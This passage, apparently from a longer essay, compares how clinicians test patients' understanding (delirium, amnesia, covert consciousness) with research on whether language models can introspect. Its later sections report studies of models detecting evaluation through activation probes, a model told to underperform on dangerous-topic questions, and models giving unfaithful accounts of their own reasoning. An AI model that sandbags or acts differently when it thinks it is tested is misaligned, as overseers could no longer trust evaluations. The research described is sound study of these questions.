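In delirium, the acute confusion that O'Keeffe's clinicians were looking for, changes from hour to hour are part of the diagnosis. Hospital staff who aren't psychiatrists can test for it with the Confusion Assessment Method, or CAM. As *A Clinical Update on Delirium* describes it, the examiner looks for four features:

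1. The confusion came on suddenly, and it fluctuates.
2. The patient is inattentive.
3. Her thinking is disorganised.
4. Her level of consciousness is altered.

The examiner diagnoses delirium if the patient's confusion is sudden and fluctuating, she is inattentive, and she has either disorganised thinking or an altered level of consciousness. The interview takes five to ten minutes and should include a formal test of cognition. This is too short to observe changes over several hours, so the examiner has to ask a nurse or a relative what the patient was like earlier, or come back.

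Suppose a woman tells the night nurse that the ward is a railway station and that she has missed her train. At nine the next morning, she correctly tells the doctor that she is in hospital with a chest infection. If he goes only by her answers, he will correctly conclude that she understands her situation at that time, but he won't learn of her lapse during the night. Her lapse also differed from Bill's. One question would have reminded Bill of the parcel, whereas she might have insisted on the railway station even after the nurse showed her the drip in her arm. If so, she lacked even a standing understanding of where she was, although it had returned by morning.

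Researchers first validated the CAM on 56 patients by comparing its results with a full psychiatric assessment. It detected 94% to 100% of the patients with delirium and correctly cleared 90% to 95% of the others. Its results in hospital use have been much less consistent, detecting 43% to 90% of patients with delirium and correctly clearing 84% to 100% of the others. Ward staff probably have less time and training than researchers, and they may also miss delirium if they fill in the form while the patient is lucid.

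### "How did I get here?"

A person with transient global amnesia suddenly becomes unable to form lasting memories, and usually recovers within a day. The condition affects three to eight people in 100,000 each year, most of them aged 50 to 70. *Guideline “Transient Global Amnesia (TGA)” of the German Society of Neurology* (Sander, Bartsch and colleagues, 2023) reports that an attack lasts six to eight hours on average, during which patients retain new information for only 30 to 180 seconds. They also can't fully recall the preceding hours or days. They always know who they are but often don't know the time or what is happening to them.

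She is wide awake and can still hold a conversation, cook a meal or drive a car. *Forgetting the Unforgettable* adds that language, calculation and abstract reasoning remain intact. Someone watching her drive home along a familiar road might see nothing unusual, because the drive relies on what she learned long ago. The problem shows in her speech, when she asks "Why are we here?" or "How did I get here?", gets an answer, and asks again a few minutes later.

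If a patient's daughter explains that they are in hospital because the patient lost her memory after a swim, the patient may be able to work out for the next minute that somebody should fetch the car from the beach and that she won't be home for dinner. She would then show most of the marks of understanding, including sensible answers to questions nobody had prepared her for. If a doctor asked why she was in hospital, she would pass during that minute and fail five minutes later, although her reasoning would be as good as before.

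The amnesic patient keeps asking questions because she has noticed that she can't explain her situation. Ann couldn't explain why she was in the car park either, but she didn't look for an explanation. A tester who recorded only that both had failed to explain their situation would miss this difference.

### Testing someone who can't answer

After a severe brain injury, a patient may be unable to speak or point, so a doctor has much less behaviour to judge by. A patient in a coma is neither awake nor aware. Some patients then begin to open their eyes and to sleep and wake in cycles, but show no sign of awareness. Doctors call this unresponsive wakefulness syndrome and used to call it a vegetative state. Patients in a minimally conscious state show definite signs of awareness, but the signs are weak and come and go.

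Examiners base these diagnoses of consciousness on behaviour. The standard test is the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised (CRS-R), which has six parts and a maximum score of 23. The diagnosis depends on particular responses, not the total score. One response from the right-hand column below is enough to diagnose a minimally conscious state.

| Part of the scale | Responses that don't count as signs of consciousness | Least demanding response that counts |
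|---|---|---|
| Auditory | startling at a sound or turning towards it | moving on command, reproducibly |
| Visual | startling at something seen | fixing the eyes on an object |
| Motor | abnormal posture, or pulling a limb away from pain | locating a painful stimulus |
| Oromotor and verbal | reflex mouth movements, or sounds | speaking intelligibly |
| Communication | none | trying to communicate, even if the answers are unreliable |

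The sixth part, arousal, rates how awake the patient is and isn't used in this decision. A patient who uses familiar objects for their proper purpose, or answers simple yes-or-no questions accurately, counts as having emerged from the minimally conscious state.

A patient who gives none of these responses may be drowsy, paralysed or unable to process language. Whether a patient responds also depends on the stimulus the examiner chooses. Patients are more likely to follow a moving mirror with their eyes than a moving person or object, and to turn towards their own name than towards another sound.

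*The misdiagnosis of prolonged disorders of consciousness by a clinical consensus* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2020) compared doctors' ordinary judgment with repeated use of the CRS-R in 137 patients who had been ill for at least 28 days. The doctors in charge agreed on a diagnosis based on each patient's behaviour on the ward, physical examinations and their own experience. They considered 89 patients unresponsive. Psychologists then examined every patient with the scale at least five times within a week and kept each patient's best result.

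Of the 89 patients the doctors had called unresponsive, the first examination showed that 22 were minimally conscious and one had emerged from that state. Later examinations found another 12 who were minimally conscious, so the doctors had been wrong about 35 of the 89, or 39%. Among all the patients, 73 turned out to be minimally conscious, and the doctors had called 34 of them, almost half, unresponsive. Only one patient turned out to be in a worse state than the doctors had thought.

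Repetition may not be the only cause of this result. The psychologists asked families what interested each patient and varied the stimuli accordingly, and some patients could have improved during the week. Because the best result counted, an extra examination could raise a diagnosis but never lower it. An eye movement that happened to look like fixation on one day would have been enough to diagnose a patient as minimally conscious. Of the 34 patients newly found to be minimally conscious, 26 gave a sign on the visual part of the scale and only four on the auditory part, where the examiner gives commands, so there is little evidence about whether most of them understood words.

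### Mornings and afternoons

In *Coma recovery scale-r*, Cortese, Riganello and colleagues (2015) reviewed the records of 19 patients in Crotone, Italy. Two examiners had tested each patient nine times in the morning and nine times in the afternoon over 13 weeks. Average scores were higher in the morning, at 7.0 against 6.3 for the seven patients diagnosed with unresponsive wakefulness and 11.0 against 10.1 for the 12 in a minimally conscious state. The difference came from the scores for vision and hearing.

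Patients in the unresponsive group gave responses typical of a minimally conscious state with a probability of 30% in the morning and 9.5% in the afternoon. The abstract describes the 30% as the chance of at least one such result in 13 weeks, but it looks more like the share of examinations that gave such a result. Individual patients ranged from 0% to 55% in the morning and from 0% to 22% in the afternoon, which would match up to five and up to two such results in nine examinations. Nineteen patients is a small sample, and the examiners were not blinded to the time of day. But they chose the two times of day when an earlier study had found patients most responsive, so a comparison with the hour after lunch might have shown a larger difference.

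The philosopher Hansen (2024), in *Modelling developments in consciousness within a multidimensional framework*, argues that researchers should treat fluctuations in a patient's responses as information about the disorder, rather than look only for stable signs behind them. He compares some of these disorders to a symphony, which is never wholly present at one moment. A patient who responds on most mornings but never in the afternoon may need different care from one who responds at random, even if their average scores are the same.

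### How many examinations are enough

Suppose that a patient can respond, but does so in only a fraction *p* of examinations. The chance that a single examination misses her is 1 − *p*. If the examinations are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the probabilities for the next, the chance that *n* of them all miss her is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 0.3, one examination misses her 70% of the time, five all miss her 17% of the time (0.7⁵), and nine all miss her 4% of the time (0.7⁹). An examiner who relies on one examination will therefore usually be wrong about this patient, and even five failures are weak evidence that she can't respond.

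In *Estimating the Minimal Number of Repeated Examinations for Random Responsiveness*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2021) estimated *p* by examining 100 patients on a ward up to 13 times each over 20 days. They stopped testing each patient at the first sign of minimal consciousness. Among the 50 patients injured by an accident or blow, 30, three, three and two showed such a sign in the first four rounds, and none did in the next nine. They estimated that *p* was about 0.81 for this group and 0.85 for the other 50 patients. They concluded that six examinations for the first group and five for the second would reduce the chance of missing a minimally conscious patient to below one in 10,000.

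That conclusion is probably too optimistic. The first round missed eight of the 38 patients who were eventually found. If each had responded with a probability of 0.81, the second round should have found six or seven of them, but it found three. This suggests that patients who respond often are found early, and that those who remain respond less often. Yang and colleagues' estimates held up in simulations where *p* varied between patients, but an average can still be misleading. If half of a group respond 90% of the time and the other half 30%, the average is 60%, and the formula predicts that five examinations will miss 1% of the group (0.4⁵). They will actually miss about 8%, nearly all from the half that seldom responds.

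Time of day also breaks the assumption of independence. Assume for simplicity that Cortese's probabilities of 30% in the morning and 9.5% in the afternoon apply to every patient. Five morning examinations will all miss a patient 17% of the time, and five afternoon examinations will all miss the patient 61% of the time. A doctor who knew only the average of about 20% would expect five failures 33% of the time, at any hour. If she always examines the patient at three o'clock, the five failures share a cause, so the later ones add less evidence than she thinks. An infection or a sedative that lasts all week has the same effect. She would learn more by spreading her visits over different hours and days.

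The formula also assumes that a patient who can't respond never seems to respond. If a chance movement looks like a response in 5% of examinations, 23% of patients who can't respond will seem to respond at least once in five examinations. Repeating the examination therefore reduces false negatives but increases false positives, unless the examiner requires more than one response.

### Imagining tennis

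Some patients follow commands without moving. In 2006 Adrian Owen and his colleagues reported asking a woman diagnosed as being in a vegetative state to imagine playing tennis or walking through her house. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which maps brain activity, showed the same patterns in her as in healthy volunteers. Other researchers have used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp.

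*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) combined results from six centres that had tested 353 adults with fMRI, EEG or both. Examiners who didn't know the brain results had also assessed every patient with the CRS-R. Of the 241 patients who didn't respond to commands at the bedside, 60 (25%) responded to them on fMRI or EEG. These 60 included 28 of the 140 patients classed as comatose or vegetative on the CRS-R. Doctors use the term cognitive motor dissociation when a patient can carry out a mental task on command but shows no movement in response to commands.

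Bodien and colleagues gave the same brain tests to 112 patients who visibly followed commands or spoke intelligibly. Only 43 of them (38%) showed a response on fMRI or EEG, so the tests missed 69 patients who had responded at the bedside. Behaviour had failed to reveal 60 other patients who seemed to follow commands during the brain tests.

The brain tests demand more of a patient than bedside tests do. To squeeze a doctor's hand, she has to understand a short request and act on it once, but in the scanner she has to remember the instruction and keep returning to the task for several minutes. She may also fail because she is less alert that day, or because her response doesn't meet the strict statistical thresholds researchers set to avoid mistaking noise for a response. In the centres' earlier studies, each with at most 16 participants, the tests detected a response in 70% to 100% of healthy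 volunteers. *Can she hear me?* (Hawkins, 2026) describes a patient who failed a scan of this kind and later recovered enough to say that she had understood the task and tried to do it. Her memory of the session could be wrong, but few patients can give any such evidence.

The true proportion of patients who can follow commands without visibly responding could therefore be higher than 25%. If the tests detected these patients only as often as they detected those who visibly followed commands, the 60 positive results would imply that about 156 of the 241 patients (65%) could follow commands. This is a rough upper guess because it assumes that none of the 60 results was a false positive. The proportion of positive results also ranged from 2% to 45% between centres, which used different tasks and recruited different patients.

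Among the patients who hadn't responded at the bedside, 36 of the 79 tested with both fMRI and EEG showed a response (46%), compared with 24 of the 162 tested with only one (15%). But the two methods agreed hardly more often than expected by chance. Bodien and colleagues suggest that patients' awareness may have fluctuated between the tests, or that the methods measure different things. Some of the positive results may also have been false.

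### Recordings made when nobody gave a command

Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026), in *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following on Electroencephalograms*, tested ten published EEG analyses for false positives on recordings of patients who had been given no commands. They added an imaginary schedule of commands to each recording, so any response an analysis found was a false positive. The check resembles Nartker's trials without an extra object, and anyone who tries to infer understanding from recordings made inside an AI model needs a similar check.

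Seven of the ten analyses found a response in no more than 7% of patients. The other three found one in 14%, 22% and 23%, and did about as badly in a second group of patients. Repeating the test made the problem worse, because each run gave another chance of a positive result. One rule labelled 14% of patients positive after a single run, and 63% had at least one positive result after seven.

If none of Bodien's 241 patients could follow commands, an analysis with a false-positive rate of 5% would still have picked out about 12 of them, and one with a rate of 23% about 55. Most of the analyses had rates much lower than 23%, and many of Bodien's patients also had fMRI, so false positives probably don't explain most of the 60 positive results. Gorenshtein and colleagues warn that their figures are not false-positive rates for patients who hear a command and don't follow it. They also had to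 reconstruct most of the analyses from published descriptions, and when they wrote independent versions of two of them, the results disagreed.

A stricter analysis doesn't have to miss real responses. The worst of the three analyses had treated measurements taken during the same command as independent. When Gorenshtein and colleagues corrected this, false positives in new patients fell from 23% to under 1%. The corrected version still found a response in 93% of sessions in which stroke patients alternated between resting and imagining movements.

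Patients' later recovery gives the brain tests some independent support. In a study by Claassen and colleagues, which Hawkins describes, some unresponsive patients followed commands on EEG. A year later, they were over four times as likely as the others to manage without a caregiver for at least eight hours a day. The tests therefore seem to detect a real difference between patients, although that difference could be less brain damage as well as an ability to understand commands.

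### What a followed command shows

Suppose Carol has an accident and can no longer speak or move. A doctor asks her to imagine playing tennis, and a brain scan shows that she does so each time he asks. She must have recognised the words, remembered the instruction and kept to it for several minutes. She has probably also grasped that the voice is addressing her, which takes a little self-locating understanding. But she could do all this while believing that she is at home in bed, or without knowing why someone is talking to her about tennis.

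Following a command therefore shows that a patient understands an instruction, but it doesn't show that she has a concept of her situation. The CRS-R partly reflects this difference, since a patient who follows commands must do more to count as having emerged from the minimally conscious state. But she can meet that requirement by using a comb or a cup correctly, without answering a question about her circumstances. A patient with transient global amnesia would easily reach the top of the scale, even though she would ask every few minutes how she came to be where she was.

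Testers can also make the opposite mistake and conclude that a patient doesn't understand her situation because she fails to follow a command. A patient whose injury has destroyed her ability to understand speech can't follow a spoken command, but she may still recognise the ward, the nurses and her own useless arm, and know that she has been badly hurt.

To find out what a patient thinks her situation is, a doctor must be able to ask her questions. *Advancing EEG-based assessment of consciousness and cognition in prolonged disorders of consciousness* (2026) describes a system that lets patients answer yes or no by imagining movements. The study had 44 participants: 14 unresponsive patients, 17 in a minimally conscious state, 11 who were paralysed but fully conscious, and two able-bodied people. The system could decode imagined movements better than chance in 73.8% of the patients, and 90%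 of these went on to answer questions, often with more than 70% accuracy.

If these results hold up, doctors could ask some unresponsive patients whether they are in a hospital, whether they have had an accident and whether they expect to go home tomorrow. They would have to ask many questions, because someone guessing the answers to ten yes-or-no questions will get at least seven right about 17% of the time. The study's rule for admitting patients to training was also one of the three that did badly on Gorenshtein's recordings. Gorenshtein's version of the rule wrongly admitted 22% of patients, but only 2% when patients also had to pass a check against chance, which the original study had reported separately.

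### What the patients may be going through

Experts disagree about what to call patients who respond only in the scanner. *Consensus on covert awareness* (2025) surveyed 96 specialists in two rounds, and the preferred term was "covert awareness". Another term, "cognitive motor dissociation", describes only a mismatch between two test results, whereas "covert awareness" also implies that the patient is aware. Aubinet, Claassen and colleagues point out in *Covert consciousness* that researchers have also treated other results as evidence of hidden consciousness, such as a complex electrical response in the brain to a magnetic pulse. A patient doesn't have to understand anything to produce that response, so it could at most be evidence that she has experiences.

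*From detection to decision* (2026) argues that brain activity cannot by itself establish that a patient is conscious. What a given pattern means depends on which theory of consciousness one accepts, and the patient cannot settle the matter by reporting her experience. This is less of a problem when testing understanding, because a patient's correct answers about where she is would count as evidence of understanding under any of these theories.

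Hawkins treats such patients in intensive care and often has to tell families whether a relative can hear them or is suffering. She recommends presuming that every patient with a disorder of consciousness is conscious, whatever the scan shows. She borrows the main argument from the philosopher Matthew Braddock, who holds that denying a conscious patient's personhood is worse than attributing personhood to an unconscious one. She therefore wants doctors to strongly consider pain relief for all these patients, while bearing in mind that it can make them less alert and interfere with rehabilitation. By contrast, an American task force declared in 1994 that patients in a persistent vegetative state were "unaware and insensate".

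Given how often both kinds of test miss people, this is a reasonable rule for deciding how to treat a patient. But it adds no evidence about any particular patient. Hawkins herself says that discovering hidden command-following increases uncertainty about patients who fail the tests as much as it reduces uncertainty about those who pass.

She also argues that doctors pay too much attention to pain and overlook existential distress. A healthy person can distract herself from thoughts about the burden of being alive, but a patient who can't move or speak has few ways of doing so. Unlike pain, this kind of distress can depend on understanding. A patient can despair because she will never walk again only if she believes that she has been injured and that the injury is permanent. Neither following a moving mirror nor imagining tennis on command shows that she believes this. She may also have believed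 it earlier in the day and forgotten it since.

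## What agents say about their own understanding

A tester who asks Carol what the siren means can check her answer against the building manager's notice. If he asks whether she already knew on the third floor that it was a drill, or why she walked down so calmly, he has little evidence besides her answer. That answer may be unreliable, since people's ratings of their own situation awareness mostly don't match how well they answer questions about the situation. Psychologists have tested people's explanations of their own actions by secretly arranging the cause of an action and then asking the person why they did it.

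### Reasons that anyone could have given

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described several experiments on how people explain their own behaviour. In one, shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody gave the position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. In another experiment, students memorised pairs of words. Learning "ocean" and "moon" made them more likely to answer "Tide" when later asked to name a detergent. They explained that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

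Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people seldom observe the processes that lead to their choices, and that they infer a plausible cause using the same theories about human behaviour that an outsider would use. Nisbett and Bellows tested this in 1977 by asking students to judge a job applicant from a file. The files differed in details such as whether she was attractive or had spilled coffee at her interview. The students then said how much each detail had influenced them, while other students, who never saw the file, guessed how much it would influence somebody. The two groups gave very similar answers, but neither group's answers matched the real effects, except for judgments of the applicant's intelligence.

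Ann could explain herself this way too. Everybody knows why people leave a building when an alarm sounds, so if a tester asks her the next day, she may sincerely say that she left because there could have been a fire. She would give the same answer whether or not she had thought this on the stairs.

### The chicken and the shovel

Surgeons have treated some patients with severe epilepsy by cutting the main connection between the two halves of the brain. In most of these patients, only the left half can speak, and it receives what the eyes see to the right of centre. A researcher can therefore show something to the right half that the speaking half doesn't see.

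In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested a patient known as P.S. They showed his left hemisphere a chicken's claw and his right hemisphere a snowy scene, then asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand, which the left hemisphere controls, chose a chicken. His left hand chose a shovel, which is useful in snow. When they asked him why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

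The half of the brain that answered had seen the shovel and the claw but not the snow. P.S. gave a reason for pointing to the shovel that suited what he could see, with no sign that it was a guess, when he could have said that he didn't know. Gazzaniga attributes such answers to an "interpreter" in the left hemisphere that constantly makes sense of what the person does. Few people have had this operation, and in P.S. it had cut off the route by which the true reason could have reached his speech. His case shows that a person can invent a reason without noticing, but not how often people with intact brains do so.

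### Defending the other photograph

In a 2005 study, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues tested 120 people with intact brains. They showed each participant pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph, except on three of the 15 trials, when he used a card trick to hand over the rejected one. On some trials, he asked the participant to explain the choice.

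Participants noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time. The figure rose to no more than 26% when the researchers included everyone who later claimed to have suspected something. Participants who missed a swap explained why they preferred a face they had just turned down. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had actually chosen wore none. Johansson and Hall call this choice blindness. Independent raters found these explanations no different from explanations of real choices in how emotional, specific or certain they were, so a tester can't pick out the invented reasons by listening for vagueness or doubt. Of the participants who had noticed nothing, 84% said they would notice if somebody tried such a trick on them.

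### What people report well

All of these people still knew their circumstances. The shoppers knew that they were in a shop and that a researcher wanted their opinion of some stockings, but they were wrong about what had caused their choice. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know a lot about what is in their minds, such as what they are attending to, what they feel and what they plan to do. Their experiments give little reason to doubt Carol if she says that she was thinking about dinner while she was on the stairs, but more reason to doubt her if she says that this made her walk slowly.

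Even the mistakes about causes may be smaller than they seem. Smith and Miller pointed out in 1978 that each participant in a typical experiment experiences only one version of it. A student who read about spilled coffee never learned how he would have judged the applicant without it, so the researchers were asking him about a difference he had no chance to observe. Newell and Shanks argued in 2014 that the shoppers may have been right to deny that position mattered to them. If a shopper looks at the stockings from left to right and, when she finds no difference, tends to prefer the pair she has just looked at, she will tend to end up with the rightmost pair without choosing it for its position.

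The accuracy of people's reports also depends on how a tester asks for them. Ericsson and Simon argued in 1980 that people report accurately on what they are attending to if they think aloud during a task, and are least reliable when asked afterwards for their reasons. In 2013 Claire Petitmengin and her colleagues repeated the experiment with the photographs, but for some choices a trained interviewer helped the participant describe in detail how she had chosen. With this help, participants detected 80% of the swaps. The interview may have just fixed the chosen face in their memories, but the result shows that choice blindness depends on the conditions.

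Other evidence can support a report. When readers of *Sense and Sensibility* said that they had zoned out, their eyes had already been moving differently before anyone asked them. A tester has good reason to believe a person's account if it concerns something the person was attending to, comes soon afterwards, and agrees with a measurement that doesn't depend on it.

### Why a model's fluency proves little

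A language model learns to write by predicting enormous amounts of human text, including diaries, memoirs and interviews in which people say that they noticed something odd, changed their minds or weren't sure. It can therefore describe convincingly how it reached a decision without having examined how it did so. Ann had to rely on ordinary knowledge of why people leave buildings, and a model has far more of that kind of knowledge than she does.

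*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes a 2023 experiment by Turpin and colleagues that closely resembles the one with the stockings. The researchers gave models multiple-choice examples in which the first option was always correct. The models then tended to choose the first option in new questions, but they generally gave other reasons for their answers and didn't mention the pattern.

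In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of internal steps estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it said that it had added the units, carried the one and added the tens. Schoolbooks explain addition this way, and the model's training text included many such explanations.

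Some self-descriptions are accurate but still tell us nothing about whether the model can examine itself. A model that says it is a language model is right, but it may only be repeating what its developers trained it to say. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Anthropic first published in October 2025, therefore sets four conditions for a report to show introspection:

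1. It is accurate.
2. It would have been different if the internal state had been different.
3. The state influences the report from within, not because the model reads its own earlier output.
4. The model has in some way registered the state as its own before describing it.

Lindsey's experiments address the first three conditions directly. He says that they offer only indirect evidence for the fourth.

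### Comparing a model with an outsider

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and his colleagues made a comparison much like Nisbett and Bellows's. They trained a model to predict properties of its own answers to hypothetical questions, such as the second letter of an answer. They trained a second model on the same records of the first model's behaviour. If the first model had relied only on those records, the second should have predicted its answers equally well. The first model did better, at least on simple tasks, which suggests that it had what philosophers call privileged access, meaning that it used information about itself that an outsider lacked.

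Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that Binder's result may satisfy the condition of privileged access without showing that the model represents its own states. A model can find the second letter of its answer without looking inward, by working out the answer and reading off the letter, just as Bill could predict which sandwich he would order by imagining the menu.

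Later comparisons have produced mixed results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports the same kind of test on two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, which learned to predict how changes to a prompt would alter their answers. Each model predicted the changes in the other's answers as well as the other did. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations of their own answers were more useful for predicting their behaviour than explanations by other models that had given the same answers, even when the other models were stronger.

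Some apparent self-knowledge disappears in such comparisons. An earlier study had found that a model could correctly report its own "temperature", a setting that controls how random its word choices are. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) compared such reports with guesses by other models that saw only the prompt and the resulting sentence. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), the models were no more accurate about themselves than the other models were, and their reports followed the style of the sentence more than the actual setting. This is unsurprising because the software applies the temperature after the model has computed its probabilities, so the model has no internal record of it.

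The outsider can also be a very simple program. Researchers had reported that models could learn to predict labels derived from their own internal activity. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers that saw only the words of the input, and these predicted the labels about as well as the models did. When they removed the connection between another set of labels and the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always giving the most common answer. The models' success therefore didn't require access to their internal activity.

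### Planting a thought

Lindsey tested this more directly by putting a known state inside the model and asking about it. As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers called activations. To find a pattern for "bread", he recorded the activations when someone asked the model to talk about bread, and subtracted the average activations for other words. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, added the bread pattern to its activations on some trials, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

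Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. To count as a success, the model had to say that it detected something before it mentioned the word, and then name the right concept. Otherwise it could have inferred the injection from what it had already written. None of the production models reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. The injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions.

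Explaining the experiment to the model seems to have helped it recognise the injected concepts. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the proportion of yes answers from 20% to 42% of 50 trials, but just two answers suggested that the model had recognised the concept.

In another experiment, similar to the one with the photographs, he inserted an irrelevant word, such as "bread", as the model's answer and asked the model whether it had meant to say that. The model usually said that the word was an accident. If he had also planted the pattern for "bread" in its activations from before the answer, it tended to accept the word as intentional. This suggests that the model uses its earlier activations to judge what it meant to say, although a researcher can mislead it by altering them.

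### Detecting something and saying "apple"

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with two large models whose weights are public, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, using 821 concepts. At the best layers, the models reported an injection fairly often but seldom named the right concept. When Qwen named a specific wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time, whatever the researchers had injected. Correct names tended to appear later in the response than wrong ones.

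Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without knowing what it is, and then guess. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people. On this view, a model names the injected concept correctly because the injection makes it more likely to talk about that concept anyway. When they stopped injecting before the model began its answer, detection hardly changed, but the model mentioned concepts injected at later layers much less often.

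The models also said yes to questions that weren't about their own injected thoughts. At many layers, they were as likely to say that another model had received an injected thought as to say that they had. At one of the better settings, Qwen claimed to feel that it had hands on 29% of trials, and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow on 16.3%. Some of its detections probably came from a general tendency to agree, but that doesn't explain why it said yes more often to the real question.

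*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which Lindsey co-authored, traces the effect inside Gemma3-27B. Features in earlier layers respond to an injection and suppress later features that would otherwise make the model answer no. The model uses largely separate mechanisms to name what was injected. The base version of Gemma, which hasn't been trained to be an assistant, reported injections about as often when there were none as when there were some. Training had also made the finished model cautious. When the researchers removed the internal direction associated with refusing requests, it detected many more injections but also raised some false alarms.

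Caution can almost completely hide the effect of an injected concept on a model's answers. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model while it processed an earlier exchange, then stopped the injection before asking whether the model had detected one. The probability that it would answer yes was close to zero whether or not there had been an injection. After an injection, its middle and later layers did carry a signal towards yes, but the last two or three layers suppressed it. Adding a document that explained how a model might detect an injection made the difference visible in the model's answers. The same document made Llama-3.3-70B less accurate.

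| Study | Model | Answers yes after an injection | Answers yes and names the concept | Answers yes without an injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | not less than the next figure | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | up to 53.9% | up to 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B | up to 31.7% | up to 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Gemma3-27B, base version | about 40% | – | 42.3% |
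| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Gemma3-27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Gemma3-27B, refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.3% | – | 0.2% |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, with document | 39.9% | – | 0.8% |

The table can't rank the models because the methods differ too much, but it shows why false alarms matter. Someone who looked only at yes answers after an injection would conclude that the base version of Gemma was much better at introspection than the finished one.

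### An injected thought or an odd prompt

A model that reports an injected thought may have noticed unusual activations, or only that something about the trial was unusual. To distinguish these possibilities, Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's result, often reported an injected thought on these trials too.

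This mistake is partly excusable, because the only other answer was that nothing had happened, and the prompt had in a sense put a thought into the model. So Singh and colleagues also let the models answer that someone had manipulated the text. Llama then did little better than chance and mostly chose the injected thought, while Qwen mostly chose the answer that nothing had happened. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues had a similar result. Their model did about as well when they falsely told it that they had retrained it as when they truthfully told it that they had altered its activations.

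Singh and colleagues argue that these successes don't establish that models can introspect, though they don't claim that models can't. They point out that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal quantity passed a threshold. The rule's reports would be accurate and would depend on the internal state, but the rule would no more understand that state than a smoke detector understands fire. The mechanism traced in Gemma is more complicated than a single threshold, but it could still produce accurate reports without understanding.

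Even a perfect score would be of limited use to a tester who wants to find out whether a model understands its situation. A model that detects a planted thought has some information about its own processing, but it may have none about who is asking, what the task is for or whether anything depends on its answer. The experiments matter to the tester mainly because they show that a model's reports about itself sometimes depend on the states they describe, and how often the reports fail to do so.

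### Reading the activations directly

Researchers can also bypass the model's reports and look for information in its activations. The simplest tool is a linear probe, a formula that gives each activation a fixed weight and adds up the results. Suppose, unrealistically, that a layer has only two activations. They average 3 and 1 when the model reads test questions, and 1 and 2 when it reads messages from real users. Subtracting the second pair from the first gives the weights 2 and −1. An average test question then scores 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5, and an average real message scores 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0. A new text with activations of 3 and 2 scores 4, so the probe classes it as a test. (This use of "probe" has nothing to do with the questions that testers put to pilots.)

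A probe doesn't ask the model anything, so it can't arouse the model's suspicion. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) therefore built probes for Llama-3.3-70B in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. They made their preferred probe by asking the model whether it was aware of being evaluated and comparing its activations on the answers yes and no. The probe separated descriptions of testing from descriptions of real use with an AUROC of 0.816, where guessing gives 0.5. Random weights gave 0.517, and prompt length gave 0.584. They chose the best layer using the same descriptions, so 0.816 is probably slightly too high, but the probe also worked on other sets of prompts.

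They then tried to find out whether the model used this information. They told it to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects, which lowered its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Adding or subtracting the probe's pattern while it answered recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, or about two percentage points. A sentence at the end of the prompt telling the model that it was in real use recovered 83% of it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the model wasn't using the information their probe had found when deciding to underperform. But it had been told to underperform, so it didn't need to consider whether it was being tested.

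### What the model represents and what it says

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, by Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, compares such signals with what models write. The August 2026 study covered Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Olmo3-7B, Olmo3-32B, Gemma4-31B and Nemotron3-49B. The researchers built a probe for each model from 16 pairs of prompts that differed mainly in whether they mentioned a real user or an evaluator. They tested the probes on real conversations and on questions from MASK, a test of honesty. Every model's probe reached an AUROC above 0.7 at its best layer.

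To measure what the models said, the researchers collected three answers to each of 1,000 MASK questions. GPT-5.4 rated each answer from 0 (no sign that the model thought it was being tested) to 3 (a sign that it was adapting strategically). Olmo3-32B scored above 0 most often, on 6.1% of its answers, and Nemotron3-49B least often, on 0.17%.

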